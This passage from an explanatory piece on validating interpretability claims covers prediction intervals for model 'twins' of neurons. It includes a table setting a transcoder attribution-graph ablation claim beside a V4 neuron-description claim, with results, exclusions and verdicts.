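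The 90% guarantee is also an average over images. If one image in ten contains drifting stripes, the interval could miss on every one of those images and still be right 90% of the time. One remedy is to divide each error by the disagreement between several twins before sorting, then multiply the cutoff from the sorted list by the twins' disagreement on the new image. The interval is then wider where the twins disagree more, and the same guarantee holds.

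For neurons, the interval covers a recorded response, so it includes noise. The example neuron has a signal power of 0.2 and a noise power of 0.8. If the noise is normally distributed, even a perfect twin needs an interval of about ±0.47 to contain 90% of the neuron's averages over ten showings.

### A validation record

Readers are less likely to overlook exclusions if researchers publish them next to the score. The record below lists them together for two claims, each narrow enough to fit one of the five kinds described earlier. The transcoder entry uses Ameisen and colleagues' ablation test, and the neuron entry uses Lad and colleagues' V4 descriptions.

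| | Transcoder claim | Neuron-twin claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The more influence feature A has on feature B in an attribution graph, the more B changes when someone switches A off in the original | Short descriptions capture what excites most V4 neurons |
| Inputs | 20 prompts | Pictures generated from the descriptions |
| Test | Switch off each feature from its own layer to two layers later, and compare the changes in later features with the graph | Compare the twin's prediction for the best picture with its predictions for 1.2 million photographs |
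| Result | Average Spearman correlation of 0.72 | 96.1% of 205 neurons passed, against 8.8% with random photographs |
| Exclusions | Inactive features, effects that work by changing attention, and whether an effect is positive or negative | 48% of recorded V4 neurons |
| Verdict | Supported as a rough ranking on similar prompts; untested for the sign of an effect | Supported for the twins of the more predictable half; untested in monkeys |

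The second verdict is "untested" because Lad and colleagues used the same twin to choose the photographs, guide the search and evaluate the result. They call an experiment on the animals an essential next step. If they also tested some of the dropped V4 neurons with pictures, they could narrow the range of 50% to 98%.
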